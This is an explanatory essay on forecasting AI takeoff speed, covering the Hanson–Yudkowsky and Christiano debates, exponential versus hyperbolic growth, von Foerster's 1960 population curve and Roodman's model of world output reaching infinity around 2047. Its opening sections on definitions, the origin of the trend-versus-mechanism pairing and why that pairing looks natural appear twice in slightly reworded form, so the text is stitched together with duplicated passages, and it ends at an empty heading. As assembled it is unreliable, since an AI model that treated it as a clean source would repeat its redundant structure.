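# Why trend extrapolation does not always predict slow AI takeoff

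## Takeoff speed and the two ways of forecasting it

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes this from timelines, meaning when such AI arrives. A forecaster can expect takeoff to begin in forty years and still expect it to last only a week.

Opinions about takeoff speed differ widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) treats these definitions as common usage. The speed matters for planning because, as Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains, a slow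 takeoff lets people test systems slightly below human ability and gives governments time to react. In a fast takeoff, people have to prepare any safety measures beforehand, without trial and error.

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters must estimate its speed indirectly. *Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. A *mechanistic model* builds the forecast from stated causes, such as how research effort turns into better AI. For example, a trend extrapolator might extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone with a mechanistic model would estimate how hard the next chip is to design and how quickly the engineers work, then derive the rate of progress from those estimates.

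Extrapolating trends and reasoning from causes have each produced forecasts of both gradual and explosive change. For understandable historical reasons, many people assume that forecasters who extend trends expect gradual change and that those who reason from causes expect an explosion.

### Where the pairing came from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", in which he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calls this perhaps the best-known form of the idea. The argument uses no historical data. Its case for rapid progress rests entirely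 on machines improving machines, and it doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each round of design would take.

The disagreement between the two methods took shape in late 2008, when economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts. According to Alexander, Hanson expected AI to change the world much as industry had, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single moment of transformation. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it vastly superintelligent within a few hours to a few years.

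Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson defended the *outside view*, which means predicting a case from the record of similar past cases and ignoring its internal details. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that we should trust only those that have already proved useful in familiar cases. Yudkowsky thought that human brains had produced all the familiar growth curves, and that the curves could not stay the same once the brains changed.

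*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) turned this into a general argument about method. A chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same. A mind running a million times faster than ours does a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if it still took eighteen months to develop the next generation of chips. The economist Robert Lucas had made a similar point about policy in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when the US central bank tried to exploit it by accepting more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and employees adjusted their expectations and the trade-off shifted. On this reasoning, a forecaster who expects the causes of a trend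 to change has to model those causes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up the case for gradual takeoff in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". His basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human brain, because chimpanzees have most of its machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers are directly trying to make AI useful and should make any easy improvements early.

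Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speed in a shared chat, which they published. One of Yudkowsky's prepared objections was that humans have no experience of self-improvement in the relevant sense, since nobody can read the source code of their own brain, copy it and run experiments on the copies. Another was that feedback loops have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. The reaction dies away in a pile with a factor of 0.999 but grows without levelling off in an almost identical pile with a factor of 1.001. Christiano wanted to measure how quickly AI was becoming more useful and project from there. They had trouble finding any near-term observation on which their predictions differed, because both expected fairly steady growth for the time being. Alexander reports that they took another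 three months to find a question to bet on.

### Why the pairing looks natural

A lot of data supports the gradualists. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that US growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the car and the computer all arrived in that time, and anyone who predicted that one of them would permanently raise the growth rate was wrong. Alexander adds a graph of British output on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to find because the curve is so smooth. Many individual technologies also follow smooth trends. A commenter on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) cites work by Nagy and colleagues in which the prices of certain chemicals followed an exponential trend for more than thirty years, though according to a note on the comment, many of the graphs look more like S-curves. In *Likelihood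 of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts describes the base rate of large breaks from trend across all technologies as extremely low, and finds no convincing argument that AI should be an exception.

Experiments also support using the outside view. People estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's shopping in detail. Yudkowsky, who reports this result, accepts the outside view for cases that closely resemble earlier ones.

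For self-improving AI, there is no comparable record of how long past takeoffs lasted. If the familiar trends are steady, and the one thing that might break them, self-improving AI, has never happened, then people who rely on trends will mostly predict a slow takeoff, and anyone who predicts a fast one will have to argue from causes. This seems to me the best case for pairing trend extrapolation with slow takeoff and causal arguments with fast takeoff, and it is a reasonable description of how the debate went.

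## Takeoff speed and the two ways of forecasting it

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes takeoff speed from timelines, which concern when such AI arrives. A forecaster can expect takeoff to begin in forty years and last a week, or to begin next year and last for decades.

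Opinions about takeoff speed differ widely. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) treats these definitions as common usage. The speed matters for planning. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains that in a slow takeoff, people can test systems slightly below human ability, and governments have time to react. In a fast takeoff, any safety measures have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

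Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters have to estimate its speed indirectly. *Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. A *mechanistic model* builds the forecast from stated causes, such as how research effort turns into better AI. For example, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster using trend extrapolation assumes that the doubling will continue. A forecaster using a mechanistic model estimates how hard the next chip is to design and how quickly the engineers work, then calculates future transistor counts from those estimates.

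Trend extrapolation and causal reasoning have each produced forecasts of both gradual and explosive change. Many people still assume, for understandable historical reasons, that forecasters who extend trends expect gradual change and those who reason from causes expect an explosion.

### Where the pairing came from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", in which he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024), a critic of the idea, calls this perhaps its best-known form. Good used no historical data. He inferred rapid progress entirely from machines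 improving machines, and he left open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each round of design would take.

The debate over the two methods took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts. By Alexander's account, Hanson expected AI to change the world much as industry had, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single moment of transformation. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it vastly superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

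They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson defended the *outside view*, which means predicting a case from the record of similar past cases and setting aside its inner details. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that forecasters should trust only those that have already proved useful in familiar cases. Yudkowsky thought that the familiar growth curves all depended on human brains, and that they could not stay the same once the brains changed.

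In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned this into a general argument about method. A chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same. A mind running a million times faster than a human one does a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if its next generation of chips still took eighteen months. The economist Robert Lucas had made a similar point about policy in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when the US central bank tried to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, employers and employees adjusted their expectations and the trade-off shifted. On this reasoning, a forecaster who expects the causes behind a trend to change has to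 model those causes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side with the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". It argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human brain, because chimpanzees have most of its machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers work directly on making AI useful and should find any easy gains early.

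The two debated this in a shared chat, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published together with Yudkowsky's written objections to the essay. Yudkowsky objected that humans have no experience of self-improvement in the relevant sense, since nobody can read the source code of their own brain, copy it and run experiments on the copies. He also objected that feedback loops have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, for example, the reaction dies away if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new neutrons and keeps growing if the average is 1.001, although the two piles are almost identical. Christiano wanted to measure how quickly AI was becoming more useful and project from there. They had trouble finding a near-term prediction they disagreed on, because both expected fairly steady growth for the time being. Alexander reports that they took another three months to find a question to bet on.

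### Why the pairing looks natural

A lot of data supports the gradualists. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the car and the computer all arrived in that time, and anyone who predicted that one of them would permanently raise the growth rate was wrong. Alexander adds a graph of British output on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to find because the curve runs smoothly through it. Many individual technologies follow smooth trends too. A commenter on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) cites work by Nagy and colleagues in which the prices of certain chemicals followed an exponential trend for more than thirty years, though the commenter concedes in a note that many of the graphs look more like S-curves. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around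 the development of AGI* describes the base rate of large breaks from trend, across all technologies, as extremely low, and finds no convincing argument for expecting more of them in AI.

Experiments also support the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by picturing this year's shopping in detail. Yudkowsky, who reports this result, accepts the outside view for cases that closely resemble earlier ones.

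There is no comparable record for self-improving AI, because an intelligence explosion has never happened. If the familiar trends are steady and only an unprecedented event like this might break them, people who rely on trends will mostly predict a slow takeoff, and anyone who predicts a fast one will have to argue from causes. This is roughly how the debate went.

### Four combinations

The first problem is choosing which trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky complained that everyone who takes the outside view seems to use a different set of past cases. Kurzweil used Moore's law, while one online commenter used beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true.

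Hanson extrapolated from the great economic transitions of the past and forecast a very fast takeoff. *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, says that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, some sixty times as fast. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduces, the article adds that if a new transition followed the pattern of the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and the world economy would double in somewhere from a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives about three weeks to three months, which is still very fast.) Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* forecasts the transition within about a century and estimates that it would take about five years. Hanson was still the gradualist in 2008 because of the expectation that the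 whole economy would speed up together, with no single AI project racing ahead of everyone else.

Causal arguments can also support different forecasts. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" as well as an explosion. In the fizzle, an AI does an amount of work *w* on improving itself, but the gain grows only with the logarithm of *w*, because the easy improvements run out and each further step takes exponentially more searching. Feeding the gain back in then adds almost nothing. If *w* is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and later rounds barely change the figure. This is the same loop that Good described, with a different assumption about returns.

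| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend extrapolation** | US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, so output goes on doubling about every 35 years. | Growth sped up about sixtyfold with industry; another such step brings doublings within weeks or months (Hanson). |
| **Mechanistic model** | Tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the total, which delays the large gains (Jones). | AI designs better AI, which designs better AI again (Good, Yudkowsky). |

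Each of the four cells represents a serious position. The fast trend cell also includes David Roodman's curve, fitted to thousands of years of world output, which goes to infinity around 2047. The slow mechanism cell includes the arguments that AI research will run short of computing power for its experiments and, from Thorstad, that good ideas become harder to find. The slow trend cell needs a small qualification because Jones reports the steady 2% but thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise it.

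In the top row, the answer depends on how much history the forecaster includes. Economic growth looks steady over 150 years in one rich country, but not over seven thousand years across the whole world. In the bottom row, the answer depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, and on what else the process needs.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the disagreement concerns the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. *Exponential growth* has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. It can be quite slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

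The simplest hyperbolic case has a growth rate proportional to size. If *Y* is the quantity and *a* a constant, then

dY/dt = aY², which gives Y = 1 / (a(T − t)),

where *T* is a fixed date. For *Y* to double, the remaining time *T* − *t* has to halve. Every doubling therefore uses up half of the time left, and the curve reaches infinity at *T*, its finite-time singularity.

Yudkowsky gets such a curve from Moore's law by adding one assumption, that the researchers themselves run on the computers. If computer speeds double every 18 months with human researchers working at constant speed, researchers running on the computers would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would then take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total time for all the doublings would never exceed 36 months.

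| Doubling | Size afterwards | Exponential: months taken (total) | Hyperbolic: months taken (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 18 (18) | 18 (18) |
| 2nd | 4 | 18 (36) | 9 (27) |
| 3rd | 8 | 18 (54) | 4.5 (31.5) |
| 4th | 16 | 18 (72) | 2.25 (33.75) |
| 5th | 32 | 18 (90) | 1.13 (34.88) |
| 10th | 1,024 | 18 (180) | 0.04, or about a day (35.96) |

Yudkowsky did not believe the figure of 36 months, and nobody should, because physical limits would slow growth long before it reached the infinity in the equation. He claimed only that faster researchers should beat the old trend by a wide margin. Still, the example shows that the two methods can be hard to separate, since the explosive forecast needs both the 18-month figure, which comes from a trend, and the feedback, which is a mechanism.

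### Why continuous does not mean slow

The quantity in the hyperbolic column grows without jumps. At every moment before month 36, it is finite and only slightly larger than it was a moment earlier. Yet it grows 32-fold in about a month between the fifth doubling and the tenth, so a continuous process can leave almost no time to react. Conversely, a sudden improvement can break a trend once and lead to nothing further.

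Whether something counts as a break also depends on the curve the observer expected. AI Impacts defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress, and it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate from the past. Someone who had fitted an exponential to the first 18 months of the table would see a sharp break from trend in the third year, but that year would look normal to someone who had fitted the hyperbola.

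Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" defines takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) World output now doubles about every 25 years by Alexander's figure, which means it grows a little under 3% a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years in which world output grew by about 19% a year on average.

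Christiano's definition of slow takeoff also leaves little time after the four-year doubling. On the hyperbola above, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the four-year doubling is followed by doublings of two years, one year and six months, and the curve reaches its singularity four years after the four-year doubling ends. This counts as slow takeoff by Christiano's definition and as moderate by Bostrom's. A steeper hyperbola, on which each doubling took less than a quarter as long as the one before, would count as fast by Christiano's definition, even though it has no jump either.

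AI Impacts looked for past exceptions to the rule, meaning times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. They found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The other case falls between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. If the estimates are roughly right, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first exception in about five thousand years.

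World output may be the wrong thing to watch, however. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky, the forecaster best known for the intelligence explosion, expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He thought regulators and slow adoption would keep earlier AI systems from showing up in the figures.

Christiano does not expect exponential growth to continue. "Takeoff speeds" describes AI as a faster step in hyperbolic growth that is already under way, and according to Alexander, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Because the word "slow" obscures this, one post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, recommends saying "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In the 2021 chat, Christiano imagined AI first doubling the overall speed of AI research. The next doubling might take only six more months, and the one after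 that three. If the halving continued, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year.

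## How a curve fitted to world output predicts a singularity

On the simplest hyperbola, the growth rate is exactly proportional to size, but history need not follow that proportion. People who fit such curves therefore use a more general equation and estimate the strength of the effect from data:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

Here *y* is the quantity that is growing, such as *gross world product* (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, and *a* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, g = a·y^B. The *growth exponent* B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the curve is the simplest hyperbola. If B is 0.55, doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

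### From the equation to a date

Solving the equation takes one substitution. Let x = y^(−B), so that *x* shrinks as *y* grows and would be zero if *y* were infinite. By the chain rule,

dx/dt = −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt = −aB.

The right-hand side contains neither *x* nor *y*, so *x* falls at a constant speed. A positive quantity that falls at a constant speed reaches zero on a definite date, *T*. That means x = aB(T − t), and converting back to *y* gives

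y = C·(T − t)^(−1/B), where C = (aB)^(−1/B).

For any B above zero, *T* is finite. (If B is zero, *x* stays at 1 forever and there is no such date.) The growth rate a·y^B is the same as a/x, which equals 1/(B(T − t)), so

T − t = 1/(B·g).

The time left is therefore one divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Here is what that means for an economy now growing at 3% a year:

| B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years until the curve is infinite |
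|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | never |
| 0.01 | 99% | 3,333 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 333 |
| 0.55 | 68% | 61 |
| 1 | 50% | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 17 |

A tiny positive B still gives a date for the singularity, but one too remote to matter, so the forecast is only interesting if B is fairly large.

Growth can keep accelerating forever without becoming infinite at any date. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that this can happen in a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, where growth rates rise with the logarithms of population and technology. The singularity comes from assuming that the growth rate rises as a power of size.

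### Friday 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) applied the equation to world population. It contrasted people with organisms that compete for food, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose population grows more slowly as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting itself from nature. If so, its growth rate should rise with its size.

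They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, checked that the estimates were independent of each other, and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

which corresponds to a B of about 1.01. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was 7%, and the margin on the date was 5.5 years. The decimal 0.87 falls in mid-November. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains the exact day as a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

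Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect an infinite number of people. In their article, they argue for holding birth rates down and warn that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, take the real forecast to be that a pattern many centuries old was about to end.

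The pattern ended decades before the predicted date. The table compares the 1960 formula's values for the middle of each year with later population estimates, which come from Yakovenko's data for 2023 and Roodman's for the other years.

| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
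| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 |

For about three decades, population kept up with the forecast or ran ahead of it. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994, though on the estimates above it fell behind the curve about a year earlier. Yet *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes that population growth had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since fallen by half. The curve required ever faster growth, and actual growth dropped below the required rate around 1974. Population had built up such a lead by then that the total took almost twenty more years to fall behind. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether a hyperbola still holds, because the total can stay close to the curve long after growth has stopped accelerating.

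Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the population record with data through 2023. The method was to plot 1/N, the inverse of population, against time. When B is 1, this is the *x* of the derivation above, so a hyperbola becomes a straight line heading for zero. From about 1800 to 2000 the data lie close to such a line, and it reaches zero in 2030. Yakovenko finds that this fast hyperbola began only around 1700, after a long period of slower growth, and so rejects von Foerster's single curve for two thousand years. After 2000, the data bend away from the line. To match the bend, Yakovenko uses

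1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²) / C.

Long before 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps 1/N from reaching zero, and population peaks at 8.23 billion in the year the hyperbola would have become infinite.

The timing of that peak depends heavily on the choice of formula. The formula is symmetrical, so the peak falls on the date the hyperbola points to, and the decline mirrors the rise. Yakovenko's curve gives 5.82 billion people in both 1998 and 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The height of the peak also looks doubtful. World population was already 8.06 billion in mid-2023, and growth of just 0.8% a year would have taken it past 8.23 billion early in 2026.

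### From population to output

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper "Population Growth and Technological Change" extended the population series to a million years and fitted it differently. Von Foerster and colleagues had fitted population directly to the calendar, with the date of the singularity as one of the unknowns. Kremer instead calculated how quickly population grew from each estimate to the next, and estimated how that growth rate depended on the starting population. The singularity follows from that relationship. According to Roodman, Kremer's data through 1960 gave a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, which is somewhat higher than von Foerster's value but also implies a singularity. Kremer explained the pattern as a feedback loop between people and ideas.

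Korotayev and Malkov fitted similar curves to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. A curve proportional to 1/(T − t)², which corresponds to a B of 0.5, accounts for 99.86% of the variation and becomes infinite on 23 July 2005. A simpler curve proportional to 1/(T − t) accounts for 99.56% and becomes infinite in 1987. Both curves fit the data closely, but their dates are almost two decades apart and both have passed, so a close fit to past output evidently doesn't tell us much about the date of a singularity.

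### Roodman's model

Roodman made the most careful attempt so far in a study dated June 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted as a preprint in May 2026. Roodman wanted to test the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. The study compares this expectation with the base rate from a much longer history, without assuming that the longer history is the better guide.

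The data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, world output rises from $1.6 billion (four million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion. These amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Many of the early figures are educated guesses. Roodman chose output over population because it seems a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. He preferred to start in 10,000 BCE because earlier numbers are even more speculative, and because people may have spread ideas quite differently before they had language.

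Roodman's main innovation was to treat chance as part of history. Kremer's method adds one random error to the growth between each pair of observations, as if the error did nothing further. In an accelerating economy, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth. Roodman therefore used a *stochastic diffusion*, an equation in which random shocks arrive continuously and their effects build up:

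dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the accelerating growth from the original equation, with *s* in place of *a*. The second allows for depreciation, such as lost knowledge and worn-out tools, so δ is negative in the fitted model. The last term contains the shocks. *W* is a continuous random walk, and σ sets the size of its effect. Roodman chose the form of the last term for convenience, because it lets him write down the exact probabilities of future output. But this form makes B govern the size of the shocks as well as the acceleration, which may misstate how random history has been.

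To check the new method, Roodman simulated thousands of histories with B set to 0.552 and tried to recover that value. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with the new one.

On the real data, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth. In simulations that start from 2019 output, the median year in which the economy becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of plus or minus 16 years. That range covers only uncertainty about the median, and it assumes that the equation is right.

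The date also depends on which data go in:

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with early output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
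| Preferred, with early output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, but stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output estimates, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

In the two rows with altered early output, Roodman divided or multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7 and changed recent ones very little. The date moved by only three or four years, so the forecast depends little on how accurate the Stone Age figures are. The choice of which years to include after 1950 matters more. Roodman mostly uses every tenth year because output may fluctuate around a trend from one year to the next, which would make B look too small. Using every year instead moves the date from 2047 to 2073.

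The last two rows give the most reason to doubt the forecast. With data up to 2000, Roodman's method puts the singularity in 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data delays it by sixteen years, to 2047. With the economist Brad De Long's estimates of historical output, the method gives 2022, which has already passed.

Roodman also ran the model on population and got a median year of 2175 for the singularity. So the same population record gives 2026, 2030 or 2175, depending on when researchers made the fit and how they treated the recent slowdown.

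Roodman used the output model to simulate 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and the real history stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weaker evidence of a good fit than it may seem, because he chose the parameters to match the real path, which should therefore run near the middle. The simulated histories also vary enormously, with some becoming infinite by 3000 BCE and others still finite in 5000 CE. The model does worse on a harder test, which predicts each observation only from earlier ones. Actual output was higher than predicted in the nineteenth century and lower than predicted in recent decades.

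### Why randomness does not remove the infinity

In Roodman's fitted model, the probability that output never becomes infinite, starting from its 2019 level, is about 10⁻⁶⁹. He had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

The earlier substitution x = Y^(−B), under which infinite output means *x* = 0, shows why. In Roodman's model, *x* drifts towards zero at a nearly constant speed while shocks push it up and down. The following figures are not in the paper but come from putting Roodman's estimates into the formulas. In 2019, *x* was about 0.0021 and was drifting down by about 0.000072 a year, a rate that takes it to zero in 28 years. Over those years the shocks typically add up to about a fifth of the distance, which can move the date around six years either way but is far too small to cancel the drift. The shocks to *x* also shrink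 as it approaches zero, while the drift stays nearly constant.

The economy would avoid the singularity altogether only if it became so small that depreciation outweighed growth. In the preferred fit, this happens at roughly a millionth of 2019 output, and a run of bad luck that shrank the economy that much would come close to ending civilization.

Luck mattered much more when the economy was tiny. Roodman fitted one version of the model to the full million years and simulated 99 histories from the beginning. Only one took off, and the rest never escaped decay. The calculated chance of never taking off was about 98%. If this version is roughly right, our existence was very unlikely, though Roodman thinks the model may omit something that kept early societies stable. When the same version starts from 2019, output is practically certain to reach infinity.

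The 10⁻⁶⁹ figure is the share of paths that avoid a singularity when every path obeys the equation. It is too small to use as the chance that the real economy will avoid one, because the economy is far more likely than that to stop obeying the equation, as population did.

### Starting again from the current growth rate

The formula for the time left can be used to check the 2047 date, though this arithmetic is not Roodman's either. A smooth curve with a B of 0.552 that becomes infinite in 2047 had 28 years left in 2019, so output should have been growing then at 1/(0.552 × 28), or about 6.5% a year.

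World output has grown more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. It doubled from $36.8 trillion in 2000 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year. If we keep Roodman's B but start from this growth rate, the time left until the singularity is 1/(0.552 × 0.037), or about fifty years. This moves the predicted date from 2047 to the late 2060s.

The two answers differ because Roodman's model calculates growth from the current level of output, not from how quickly output has been growing. The model predicts growth of around 6.5% for an economy of $73.6 trillion, so under the model the slower growth of recent decades was bad luck. Past bad luck doesn't make future bad luck more likely, so the median path returns to fast growth immediately. Starting again from 3.7% assumes that whatever slowed the economy will persist, but that growth will still accelerate from this lower rate.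 Neither assumption is obviously right, but the second seems safer to me for the near future because the shortfall has lasted for decades.

Growth since 2019 is also evidence against a singularity in 2047. On the smooth curve, world output in 2026 would be growing by about 8.6% a year and would be about two-thirds higher than in 2019. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, it would be only 23% higher.

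Restarting the calculation changes the predicted date of the singularity, but output still reaches infinity for any positive B. If growth then stays at 3.7% instead of accelerating, a forecaster who keeps the same B and repeats the calculation every year will always predict a singularity about fifty years away.

### What a predicted infinity means

World output can't be infinite, so the curve must fail before it reaches infinity. Roodman takes this as a sign that the model is outside the range where it works. Physicists similarly treat infinities in their equations as a warning that something they could safely ignore has become important. The 1960 population curve also fails if we follow it far enough back in time. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it reaches a single human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

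Roodman suggests several things that the output curve leaves out. New ideas take time to spread, whereas in the equation they spread instantly. The delay may not matter when the economy grows by 1% a year, but it certainly would at 1% an hour. The model also holds investment rates fixed, although people would presumably change their behaviour in an economy growing that fast. And production needs energy and natural resources, which are limited.

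These omissions rule out infinite output, but not necessarily a period of very fast growth first. On the smooth curve ending in 2047, growth passes 20% a year in about 2038, when output is nearly eight times its 2019 level. If the curve failed then, it would still have correctly predicted the largest economic change in history. World output would have doubled in the four years from 2034 to 2038, and if the curve held for longer, the first doubling within a single year would come in 2043–44. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such growth.

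Roodman also concludes that the world economy may be unstable. When an economy's growth depends on its size, small differences early on can become huge later. Roodman simulated two economies in which technology, capital, population and skills all depend on output and help to produce it. Both began with the same population, but technology, capital and skills each started at 0.03117 in the first economy and 0.03107 in the second, about 0.3% less. The first stagnated for a long time and then exploded, while the second sank into permanent poverty.

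Roodman then gave the successful economy a stock of natural resources that production depletes and that slowly renews itself. The extra resources brought the takeoff forward by about a thousand years, but the economy then consumed them faster than they could recover, and output collapsed to zero. The simulation is crude, as Roodman admits, since nobody in it reacts to the approaching shortage, but it shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years, much as ours has, and then crash instead of growing without limit.

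## Whether the historical record supports accelerating growth

Roodman's curve is a useful guide to the future only if growth accelerated for thousands of years. The growth rate may instead have risen just once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, in which case fitting a hyperbola to the whole record treats one event as a long-run pattern. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel found very little sign of a hyperbolic trend before modern times. He thinks a one-time rise fits the evidence at least as well.

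### Where the early figures come from

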